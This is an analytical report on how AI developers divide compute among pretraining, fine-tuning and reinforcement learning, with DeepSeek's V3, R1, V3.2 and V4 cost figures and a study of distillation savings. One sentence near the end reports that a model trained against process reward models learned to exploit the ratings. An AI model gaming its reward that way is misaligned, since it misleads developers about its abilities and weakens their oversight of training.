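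Fine-tuning corrects every decision, but some of the corrections are wrong. RL's reward is reliable, but a learner earns it only when every decision in a series is right. With six decisions between two options each, a learner that guesses at random earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts (0.5⁶), while one that gets each decision right 90% of the time earns it in 53%. RL therefore starts very slowly, and some fine-tuning beforehand speeds it up. Similarly, when Patel and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics without fine-tuning it first, its rewards initially stayed near zero.

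Patel and colleagues found that the best split between pretraining, fine-tuning and RL always gave pretraining the largest share. As the budget grew, RL's share rose at first and then fell. Longer fine-tuning improved the accuracy that RL eventually reached, so with a large budget, moving compute from RL to fine-tuning became worthwhile. More errors in the fine-tuning data shifted the best split back towards RL.

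This doesn't necessarily contradict the chess result. Shen and colleagues used a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so their extra compute could go only to pretraining or RL. Their budgets may also lie in the range where RL's share is still rising. The fall may matter less in practice, because the equations leave out the difficulty of getting fine-tuning data, and developers often run short of good worked solutions before they run short of compute. We can't infer from single-layer learners at what budget a language model's best RL share would peak, or whether it would peak at all.

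### The split within the RL budget

The RL slope, and with it the best share, also depends on how the developer uses the RL compute. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide it into three parts:

- generating attempts
- updating the model
- calculating rewards

One study trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with two attempts per problem, and varied how a roughly fixed amount of compute was divided. To save compute, it trained only a small set of parameters added to each model.

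When simple rules calculated the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward with about 72% of compute used for updates. With a process reward model, a separate model that rates the steps of a solution, the best update share was about 44%. Running the reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, also used part of the budget, so the lower share doesn't mean that the model needed less learning.

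On separate mathematics tests, the settings with the most updates usually did best regardless of the type of reward. The best accuracy for each type was between about 70% and 71%, on 500 problems in total, so the differences could easily be chance. Wilhelm and Kao don't claim that any one division is best in general. Their accounting shows that two developers can report the same RL compute even if their models got quite different amounts of practice and learning.

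Developers also have to choose between trying more problems and making more attempts at each. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends more problems when the budget allows only a few training steps, and more attempts per problem as the number of steps grows. It also finds that the return on RL compute depends on how well the problems suit the base model, which is another reason not to expect the same slope for every developer.

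### Does RL sharpen old abilities or add new ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a base model to solve problems that were out of reach. Some think it mostly makes the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already find with enough attempts. If that is all RL does, new abilities have to come from pretraining or from a stronger model's outputs, and a developer that wants them should put less of its training budget into RL.

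The best-known case for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

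Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Programming tests, where guessing hardly ever works, gave similar results.

RL might struggle to go further because it learns from differences in reward. If the model never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same reward and RL learns nothing from it. Even if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts give only a 1.6% chance of at least one success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle, and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

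Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to versions saved during pretraining. In the version saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL, that share fell during RL, and they concluded that fine-tuning causes RL to narrow the range of problems the model solves.

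That explanation can't cover everything, because Yue and colleagues found the same loss of range in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. The number of attempts may account for some of the disagreement, since 32 may be too few for a base model to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also started from very weak models, which had more to learn. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some of their RL runs failed to improve, and the reported gains come from the runs that worked.

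More detailed evidence suggests that RL both reinforces answers a model already prefers and makes some unlikely correct answers more likely. On easy puzzles in the chess experiments, it mostly reinforced the model's preferred moves. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@1 improved so much more than pass@16.

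Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model. RL had raised its accuracy on 120 contest problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but used the RL model's preferred next token wherever the two models disagreed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

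The base model could therefore generate most of a solution itself once something steered it at a few points. But power sampling, which only makes the base model's likely outputs even more likely, brought no gain on these problems. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model alone solved 61.4%, so some of the range lost during RL was recoverable. Zhang and colleagues had to run both models at every token, so their method is useful for studying RL but can't replace it.

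Even if RL only sharpens the base model, that alone is no reason for developers to cut back on RL now. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the base model solved far more AIME problems within 1,024 attempts than the RL-trained model solved in one. Most users want one good answer, so there was still much to gain from making the rare successes common. Yue and colleagues likewise found a large gap between the RL-trained model's score in one attempt and the base model's in 256, with all six RL algorithms they tried. The case for moving compute back to pretraining becomes strong when that gap has nearly closed, or when current RL methods can't narrow it further.

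### Mixing the stages

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can overlap pretraining and RL, whereas the question of how to split the budget assumes that pretraining ends before RL begins. The paper's form of RL trains the model to predict the tokens of its own correct answers, much as pretraining trains it to predict ordinary text, so one training process can use both kinds of data. If two of 16 attempts succeed, each correct answer gets eight times the weight of a piece of ordinary text, and the wrong answers get none.

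Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solved puzzles, then used RL on new puzzles. In the mixed version, they added the solved puzzles to the last part of pretraining and kept using them throughout RL. For the same total compute, the best mixed runs beat the best runs with separate stages in accuracy with one attempt and in the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts. If this holds for large models, developers would have to decide how to change the mixture over time as well as how much compute to give each kind of training, and the best split for separate stages might no longer apply.

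### What a weaker base model costs a follower

A follower with less pretraining compute starts RL from a lower score and probably also gains less from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase adds 12 points to the leader's score and 10 to the follower's. If both increase RL compute 1,000-fold from the same starting level, the leader gains 36 points and the follower gains 30. To gain 36, the follower would need four times the leader's RL compute, and its final score would still be lower because it started lower.

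The chess law makes this worse for the follower, because the best RL share is smaller at smaller budgets. If the leader had ten times the follower's total budget, and the best RL shares were 28% for the leader and 20% for the follower, the leader would have 14 times as much RL compute and nine times as much pretraining compute. In the simple model, the leader would have ten times as much of each.

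Better data can partly make up for less pretraining compute. Bansal and colleagues compared two ways to prepare a model for RL on contest-style mathematics. Pretraining a model four times as large on the same text took about four times the compute and raised scores both before and after RL, but did not increase the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's 50 billion took about 20% more compute and made the gain from RL much larger. A follower that concentrates on a few subjects may therefore get good returns from RL in those subjects without matching the leader's pretraining, although the models tested were tiny by current standards.

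The follower can also check whether its base model is ready before starting a long RL run. In the same experiments, models that solved more problems within a given number of attempts before RL generally solved more after it. If the base model almost never succeeds on the target problems, the follower should first put more compute into pretraining, or into training on text closer to those problems.

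## How did DeepSeek divide its limited compute?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, turned its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 with about 5% as much chip time as it had used to train V3. By late 2025, it was using more than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Its largest pretraining run in 2026 used about three times as much compute as V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, its later models come close to the best closed models in contest mathematics and much everyday programming. They are further behind in factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

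### V3 and its pretraining bill

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the training run in GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Share | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 4.3% | $0.238 million |
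| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training on longer texts, after which V3 could handle 128,000 tokens at once.

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters used per token × tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second.

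These figures are plausible under the usual scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that V3 required 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's total.

### R1 for $294,000

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3's base model. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, using simple rules to check answers, run code and enforce a format. R1-Zero learned to reason at length, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and RL, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. Partway through, the model wrote many candidate answers, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, including the best of those answers.

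DeepSeek disclosed the training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to an appendix to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, both on 512 H800 chips.

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
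| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total matches the $294,000 that heise online (*Deepseek-R1*) and other outlets reported. In GPU-hours, it is about 5% of V3's total. The share in FLOP is probably lower, because chips run more slowly in RL. At the utilisation rates Denain and Wu assume, it would be roughly half the GPU-hour share.

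DeepSeek spent more than two-thirds of the money on R1-Zero, which was mainly an experiment. A developer that already knew its result could have skipped much of that work.

### What the price leaves out

The $294,000 covers only the rental value of the chips during these runs. The largest omission is the cost of training V3, the model these runs started from. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that public discussion often confused V3's pretraining with R1's RL. The two together cost about $5.9 million.

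That sum excludes the experiments behind both models. Before training R1, DeepSeek tested its approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also leaves out earlier research and trials of architectures, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* adds staff and the cost of owning the hardware to these exclusions. It gives the example of Multi-Head Latent Attention, a memory-saving method used in both V2 and V3 that took a team several months to develop.

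Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its R&D compute for V3 and R1 cost about $26 million to $61 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's real share is unknown.

It is also uncertain how limited DeepSeek's compute was. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100 chips, which US export controls keep Nvidia from selling to China. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in the supplement to the *Nature* paper.

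The published costs are therefore much better evidence of how DeepSeek divided its compute between stages than of what it costs to catch up with a leader.

### Methods that stretched the compute

V3 saves compute by using only about one in 18 of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks the few that score highest for the current token. A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times the compute for the same text. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could match V3's performance with fewer parameters.

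Routing saves time only if tokens are spread fairly evenly across the experts. When most tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold the others are underused. Developers often add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score, which affects only the choice of experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

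DeepSeek did much of V3's training in low precision, using 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster and need less memory to store them, but the rounding errors can harm training. DeepSeek describes V3 as the first proof that the method works on an extremely large model. DeepSeek also arranged the calculations so that the chips could keep working while they exchanged data.

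For its V4 models, DeepSeek reduced the precision of the experts' parameters to 4 bits, including when the models generate rollouts during RL. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this saves memory and data transfer on existing chips but doesn't raise the peak speed of the arithmetic.

**GRPO.** DeepSeek's RL algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization. An older algorithm, PPO, normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. In the version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later model, the advantage of attempt i is

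Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

where Rᵢ is the reward for that attempt and mean(R) is the average for the group. Suppose that four of 16 attempts succeed, and that a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. DeepSeek saves the compute and memory that a second network would need, although it has to generate a whole group of attempts for every problem.

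DeepSeek also reduced the compute that attention needs in long texts. In V3.2, a lightweight component scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention mechanism reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token text. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, needs 27% of the FLOP per token that V3.2 needs, even though it has more active parameters. These savings apply to RL rollouts as well as to serving customers.

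### V3 also learned from an R1-type model

V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours partly because DeepSeek had done some of the work elsewhere. During post-training, it improved V3's reasoning by distilling from a model in the R1 series, including habits such as checking and reflecting on its own steps. DeepSeek then built the released R1 on V3's base model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records that DeepSeek also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1 on tasks other than reasoning.

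DeepSeek must therefore have had an earlier R1-type model before it finished V3. The 5,000 hours can hardly include that earlier model's training, since R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many. V3's base model came before this exchange, and DeepSeek says it pretrained the base model only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data.

The exchange makes it hard to assign compute to a single model. DeepSeek could run RL once and reuse the results in a stage of training that needed much less compute. It did the same when it distilled R1 into several small models.

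### V3.2 moved compute into RL

By December 2025, DeepSeek thought open models were falling behind partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* puts the model's post-training budget at more than 10% of its pretraining cost. A later passage gives the same figure for RL alone.

The percentage is ambiguous because DeepSeek didn't pretrain V3.2 from scratch. It took the base version of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus, and trained it on another 946 billion tokens to introduce the new attention mechanism. At V3's rate of about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, this would have taken about 170,000 GPU-hours. A tenth of that is 17,000, far less than R1 took, so "pretraining cost" almost certainly includes the original pretraining. A tenth of V3's pretraining is 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times the total for R1. This is a minimum, and the true figure could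 be much higher.

DeepSeek used the larger budget to train specialists in six fields:

- mathematics
- programming
- logical reasoning
- general agent tasks
- coding by agents
- search by agents

DeepSeek trained each specialist model with its own large RL run. The specialists then generated training data for a single model, which nearly matched them. Further RL on a mixture of tasks removed the remaining difference.

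In the simple model from the previous section, RL's best share of the budget is a quarter. A developer that used 5% of its compute for RL, as DeepSeek did with R1, would need about 25% more total compute to match the best split. At V3.2's minimum share of about 9%, it would need about 11% more. By this model, raising RL's share was an improvement, and DeepSeek expects more RL to improve reasoning further. But another tenfold increase from 266,000 GPU-hours would take about 2.4 million more, almost as many as V3's pretraining.

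DeepSeek also had to decide how much inference compute its models should use. It penalised long answers when training V3.2, to keep the model cheap to run, and relaxed the penalty for an experimental version called Speciale. The table gives DeepSeek's results, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) | 97.5% (16,000) |
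| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) | 2708 (22,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 91.9% (8,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 37.7% (15,000) |

Speciale matched or beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro in both contests, but used 1.7 times as many tokens in one and 3.5 times as many in the other. On the two tests that depend more on knowledge, it used about twice as many tokens and still scored lower. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with fewer FLOP than the leading closed models used.

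### V4 brought larger runs and many teachers

DeepSeek returned to pretraining in 2026. Applying the 6 × N × D formula to its published figures gives:

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
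| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token it processes and 16 billion for each token it generates. The table uses 16 billion because the model predicts every token in pretraining.

For post-training, DeepSeek again trained specialists with fine-tuning and GRPO, but it changed how it combined them. It dropped the final stage of mixed RL and used on-policy distillation instead. The combined model, or student, writes its own answers. At each token, a teacher that specialises in the subject supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student minimises

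loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of teacher i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The student therefore gets detailed feedback on every token instead of a single score for the whole attempt. The teachers still need RL, so distillation doesn't replace it. Distillation lets DeepSeek run RL separately for each skill, without one skill interfering with another, and then combine the results in one model. V4 had more than ten teachers. V4.1-Flash had more than 40, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

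Neither report gives GPU-hours or a budget share for post-training, so the trend from 5% to over 10% can't be extended to 2026. The number of teachers is a poor guide to post-training compute, because RL runs can differ greatly in size.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows coding scores that keep rising with more RL steps. It credits essentially all the gains from post-training to better tasks and environments, since the algorithms were standard. But better post-training doesn't explain the whole improvement over V4-Flash, because V4.1-Flash also had about 1.7 times the pretraining compute and nearly twice the total parameters.

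### Did the compute deficit matter?

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests in DeepSeek's own evaluation. This could mean that differences in compute matter little, or that RL on reasoning was new and required little compute, so anyone with a good base model could make the same early gains.

R1's compute use fits the second interpretation better. R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3, so a large relative increase in RL would still have added little to the total. Pretraining the base model alone took 18 times as many GPU-hours as R1. DeepSeek also published V3's parameters, so another developer with 512 H800s could have repeated the R1 runs in under two weeks if it had the methods and training problems.

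*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier. Early gains that took little compute don't explain how DeepSeek kept up after them. By the time of V4-Pro, DeepSeek had increased its pretraining compute, spent more compute on RL and developed more efficient methods, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

The two V4 models give a cleaner view of what compute buys, since DeepSeek trained them in much the same way. V4-Pro had 3.9 times the pretraining compute of V4-Flash. With both at their highest reasoning effort, they scored as follows:

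| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (agent tasks on a command line) | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 34.1% | 57.9% |

The extra compute made almost no difference in contest mathematics, where both models were near the top of the scale, but it made a large difference in recalling facts. V4-Pro also has 5.6 times as many total parameters, which probably helps it store facts, so the extra compute may not explain all of the difference in recall.

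V4.1-Flash shows how quickly better methods can make up for less pretraining. The table compares it with V4-Pro and two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software tasks) | 62.7% | 74.2% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.9% | 90.6% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.4% | 31.2% | 51.8% | 39.9% |
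| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 94.1% |

V4.1-Flash used less than half of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, but it did better than V4-Pro on all three agent tests and only slightly worse in science. It matched the closed models on two of the agent tests but was well behind them on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks DeepSeek says require expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it scored 36.8%, compared with 56.3% for Opus 5.

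DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself, and results on agent tests depend partly on the software around the model. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute matters little, because DeepSeek should then have been about equally close to the frontier on every kind of test. Its methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given score, but DeepSeek publishes them, so leading labs with more chips can use them too.

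## How much compute do followers save by copying outputs and methods?

A follower that trains on a stronger model's solutions can probably avoid most of the RL compute it would otherwise need for mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's figures suggest that this cuts RL compute by a factor of between 10 and several hundred on one set of contest problems, depending on how well the alternative RL run would have scaled. Published methods mainly save a follower the experiments needed to find out what works. Neither kind of copying saves much pretraining compute.

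### Outputs and methods

A follower copies outputs by asking the leader's model many questions and fine-tuning its own model on the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. This is called distillation, and it passes on some of the results of the leader's RL. A follower copies methods by reading the leader's papers and code and repeating the training on its own chips. It skips the search for the method but still needs the compute for the final run.

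A developer that owns both the teacher and the student can distil more thoroughly than a customer of a closed model, who usually gets only the text. The developer can train the student on the teacher's internal scores for possible next tokens, a method Epoch AI describes in a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. DeepSeek combines its specialist models in a similar way.

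The essay divides the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: the teacher's training, the teacher's generation of outputs and the student's training. Rules for counting training compute typically include only the student's training, but the omitted parts can be large. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text with the help of GPT-4o took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget.

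### Why a solution teaches more than a verdict

In RL, a model has to find a successful attempt before it can learn from one. If it succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average. For a model with N parameters, generating an attempt and training on it takes about 8 × N FLOP per token, while training on a ready-made solution takes only 6 × N. For solutions of equal length, RL therefore needs 8/(6 × p) times as much compute per successful example:

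| Success rate | Attempts per success | Compute relative to a ready-made solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 10 | 13 times |
| 1% | 100 | 133 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,333 times |

The ratio is lower if the developer trains only on the successes, falling from 133 to 34 at a success rate of 1%. The student can also train on the same solution several times without generating anything.

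A solution also gives more detailed feedback, with a target at every token instead of at most one bit for a whole attempt. The student learns nothing from many of these targets because it would have chosen the same token anyway. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that a base model and its RL-trained version disagreed on about 4% of tokens. If a student differed from its teacher that rarely, an average R1 training example of 5,355 tokens would still correct the student at about 200 of them.

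Some of those corrections would concern only style. RL also has advantages that the table leaves out, since a model learns from its failures and practises on text it wrote itself.

### DeepSeek's test on a 32B model

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy with RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of over 5 million attempts. DeepSeek fine-tuned another copy, without RL, for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples produced while building R1.

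| Test | After RL | After distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

On AIME, the distilled model did better with one attempt than the RL-trained model did with 64. The RL-trained model roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, so the RL run wasn't unusually poor.

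DeepSeek doesn't report the compute used in either run, but we can estimate the ratio. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so fine-tuning for two or three passes processes 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens, at 6 × N FLOP per token. The average length of the RL attempts is unknown. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, RL took about 3 or 4 times as much compute as fine-tuning, and if they averaged 10,000, it took 5 to 8 times as much. The ratio in chip-hours is probably about twice the compute ratio, because chips perform fewer operations per second in RL.

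That ratio does not adjust for RL's final AIME score, which was 26 points lower. Cheng and colleagues measured RL gains of 13 to 22 points on the same test per tenfold increase in compute. At those rates, closing the gap would take 15 to 90 times as much RL compute, which makes the total saving roughly 40 to 700 times. If better RL methods have doubled the gain per tenfold increase, the total saving falls to between 10 and 75 times.

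I would treat these only as rough magnitudes, because the slopes come from a smaller model and the calculation extends them well beyond the data. RL might also stop improving before it gets that far. In Cheng and colleagues' RL runs, the fitted ceilings were well below the score that the same base model reached after fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. If those ceilings are right, no amount of the same RL would match distillation.

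Followers also have to pay for the traces (solutions with their reasoning). At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $108,000, over a third of what DeepSeek reported for training R1. A follower that would otherwise do RL on that scale therefore saves little money. The saving grows with the leader's RL budget, because the price of a trace doesn't depend on how much RL went into the teacher.

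### Small sets of traces

A student model can learn to reason at length from very few examples. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected problems with solutions from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. The fine-tuning took about seven H100 GPU-hours and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 27% to 50%. Forcing the fine-tuned model to think for longer raised the score to 57%.

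Seven GPU-hours is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming the chip runs at peak speed. DeepSeek's RL run on a model of the same size scored 47% and took at least 250 times as much compute, if its attempts averaged 5,000 tokens. The comparison favors s1 because Alibaba had already post-trained the model s1 started from. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference is one problem.

A thousand solutions are too few to have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably taught it to use what it already knew, by checking its steps and trying again. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on their full collection of 59,000 examples. This took 394 GPU-hours, and the model scored 53%, hardly better than the one trained on the selected thousand. A 32B model trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, so larger sets can still add a lot, though the teacher and the starting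 model also differed.

The choice of teacher also matters. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used more than 1,000 experiments to find out which questions, teachers and filters produce the best training data. A 7B model trained on the final set of 1.2 million examples scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The teacher was QwQ-32B, which produced better training data than R1 even though R1 did better on some of the target tests. A follower may therefore lose little if it doesn't have access to the best model.

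### The student's base model still matters

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six models, all with the same data:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
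| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME by about 20 points but trailed it by 16 on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. The students' scores generally rose with size. Llama 70B did slightly worse than Qwen 32B on AIME and slightly better on GPQA, so the base model's training also affects the scores. A follower can't make up for a weak base model by collecting the same traces as other followers.

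Benchmark scores may also overstate what a student model has learned. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly picked up its style. On tasks that the training answers didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Those answers had no long reasoning traces, so students trained on such traces may generalise better. Still, DeepSeek notes that its 800,000 examples are mostly single exchanges, which could limit a model in longer conversations.

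### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model can outperform its teacher if it trains on a selection of the teacher's best answers. DeepSeek took most of its 800,000 training examples from an intermediate version of R1 that scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, and kept only correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company then fine-tuned V3's base model on these examples, and the resulting model scored 78.1%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* instead describes this step as further training of the intermediate version, in which case the model improved by training on its own selected answers. Selection helped in either case, but it only works where a developer can tell which answers are right.

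Running RL after distillation is another way for a student model to surpass its teacher. DeepSeek skipped this step for its six small models, although it expected RL to improve them substantially. R1's own training suggests how the gain from RL depends on earlier training. RL raised an early version, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, from 59.0% to 74.0% on AIME. After fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, the final round of RL added only 1.7 points on AIME, but it raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1746 to 2029. That round also aimed at general helpfulness, so it isn't a clean test of how much RL can still add in mathematics.

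A follower would probably use the least compute by distilling first, then running its own RL where traces are scarce or the teacher is weak. Starting RL from a higher success rate also saves compute, because a model that solves 10% of its practice problems instead of 1% needs a tenth as many attempts per success. RL still needs tasks and ways to check the answers, which a collection of traces doesn't supply.

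### What published methods save

Some open recipes are more complete than others. DeepSeek published the GRPO algorithm, its main training settings and the reward rules, but not R1's training data. The Allen Institute for AI released Tulu 3 (2024) with post-training data, code and evaluation tools. With Olmo 3 (2025), it also released data and saved models from every stage, starting with pretraining. A follower can start from one of those saved models to test a change to a late stage without repeating the earlier ones.

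Followers can also learn from reported failures. Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried RL on 7B and 16B models, but their answers got longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve. DeepSeek also tried process reward models, but found it hard to define a reasoning step or judge whether it was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the ratings. Tree search was difficult because of the huge number of possible continuations at each token. DeepSeek says these failures don't rule the methods out, but followers have reason to start elsewhere.

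Khatri and colleagues developed their recipe through experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, almost three times what DeepSeek used for R1. A developer that adopts the recipe can skip most of those experiments, but still has to run some tests on its own model and data.

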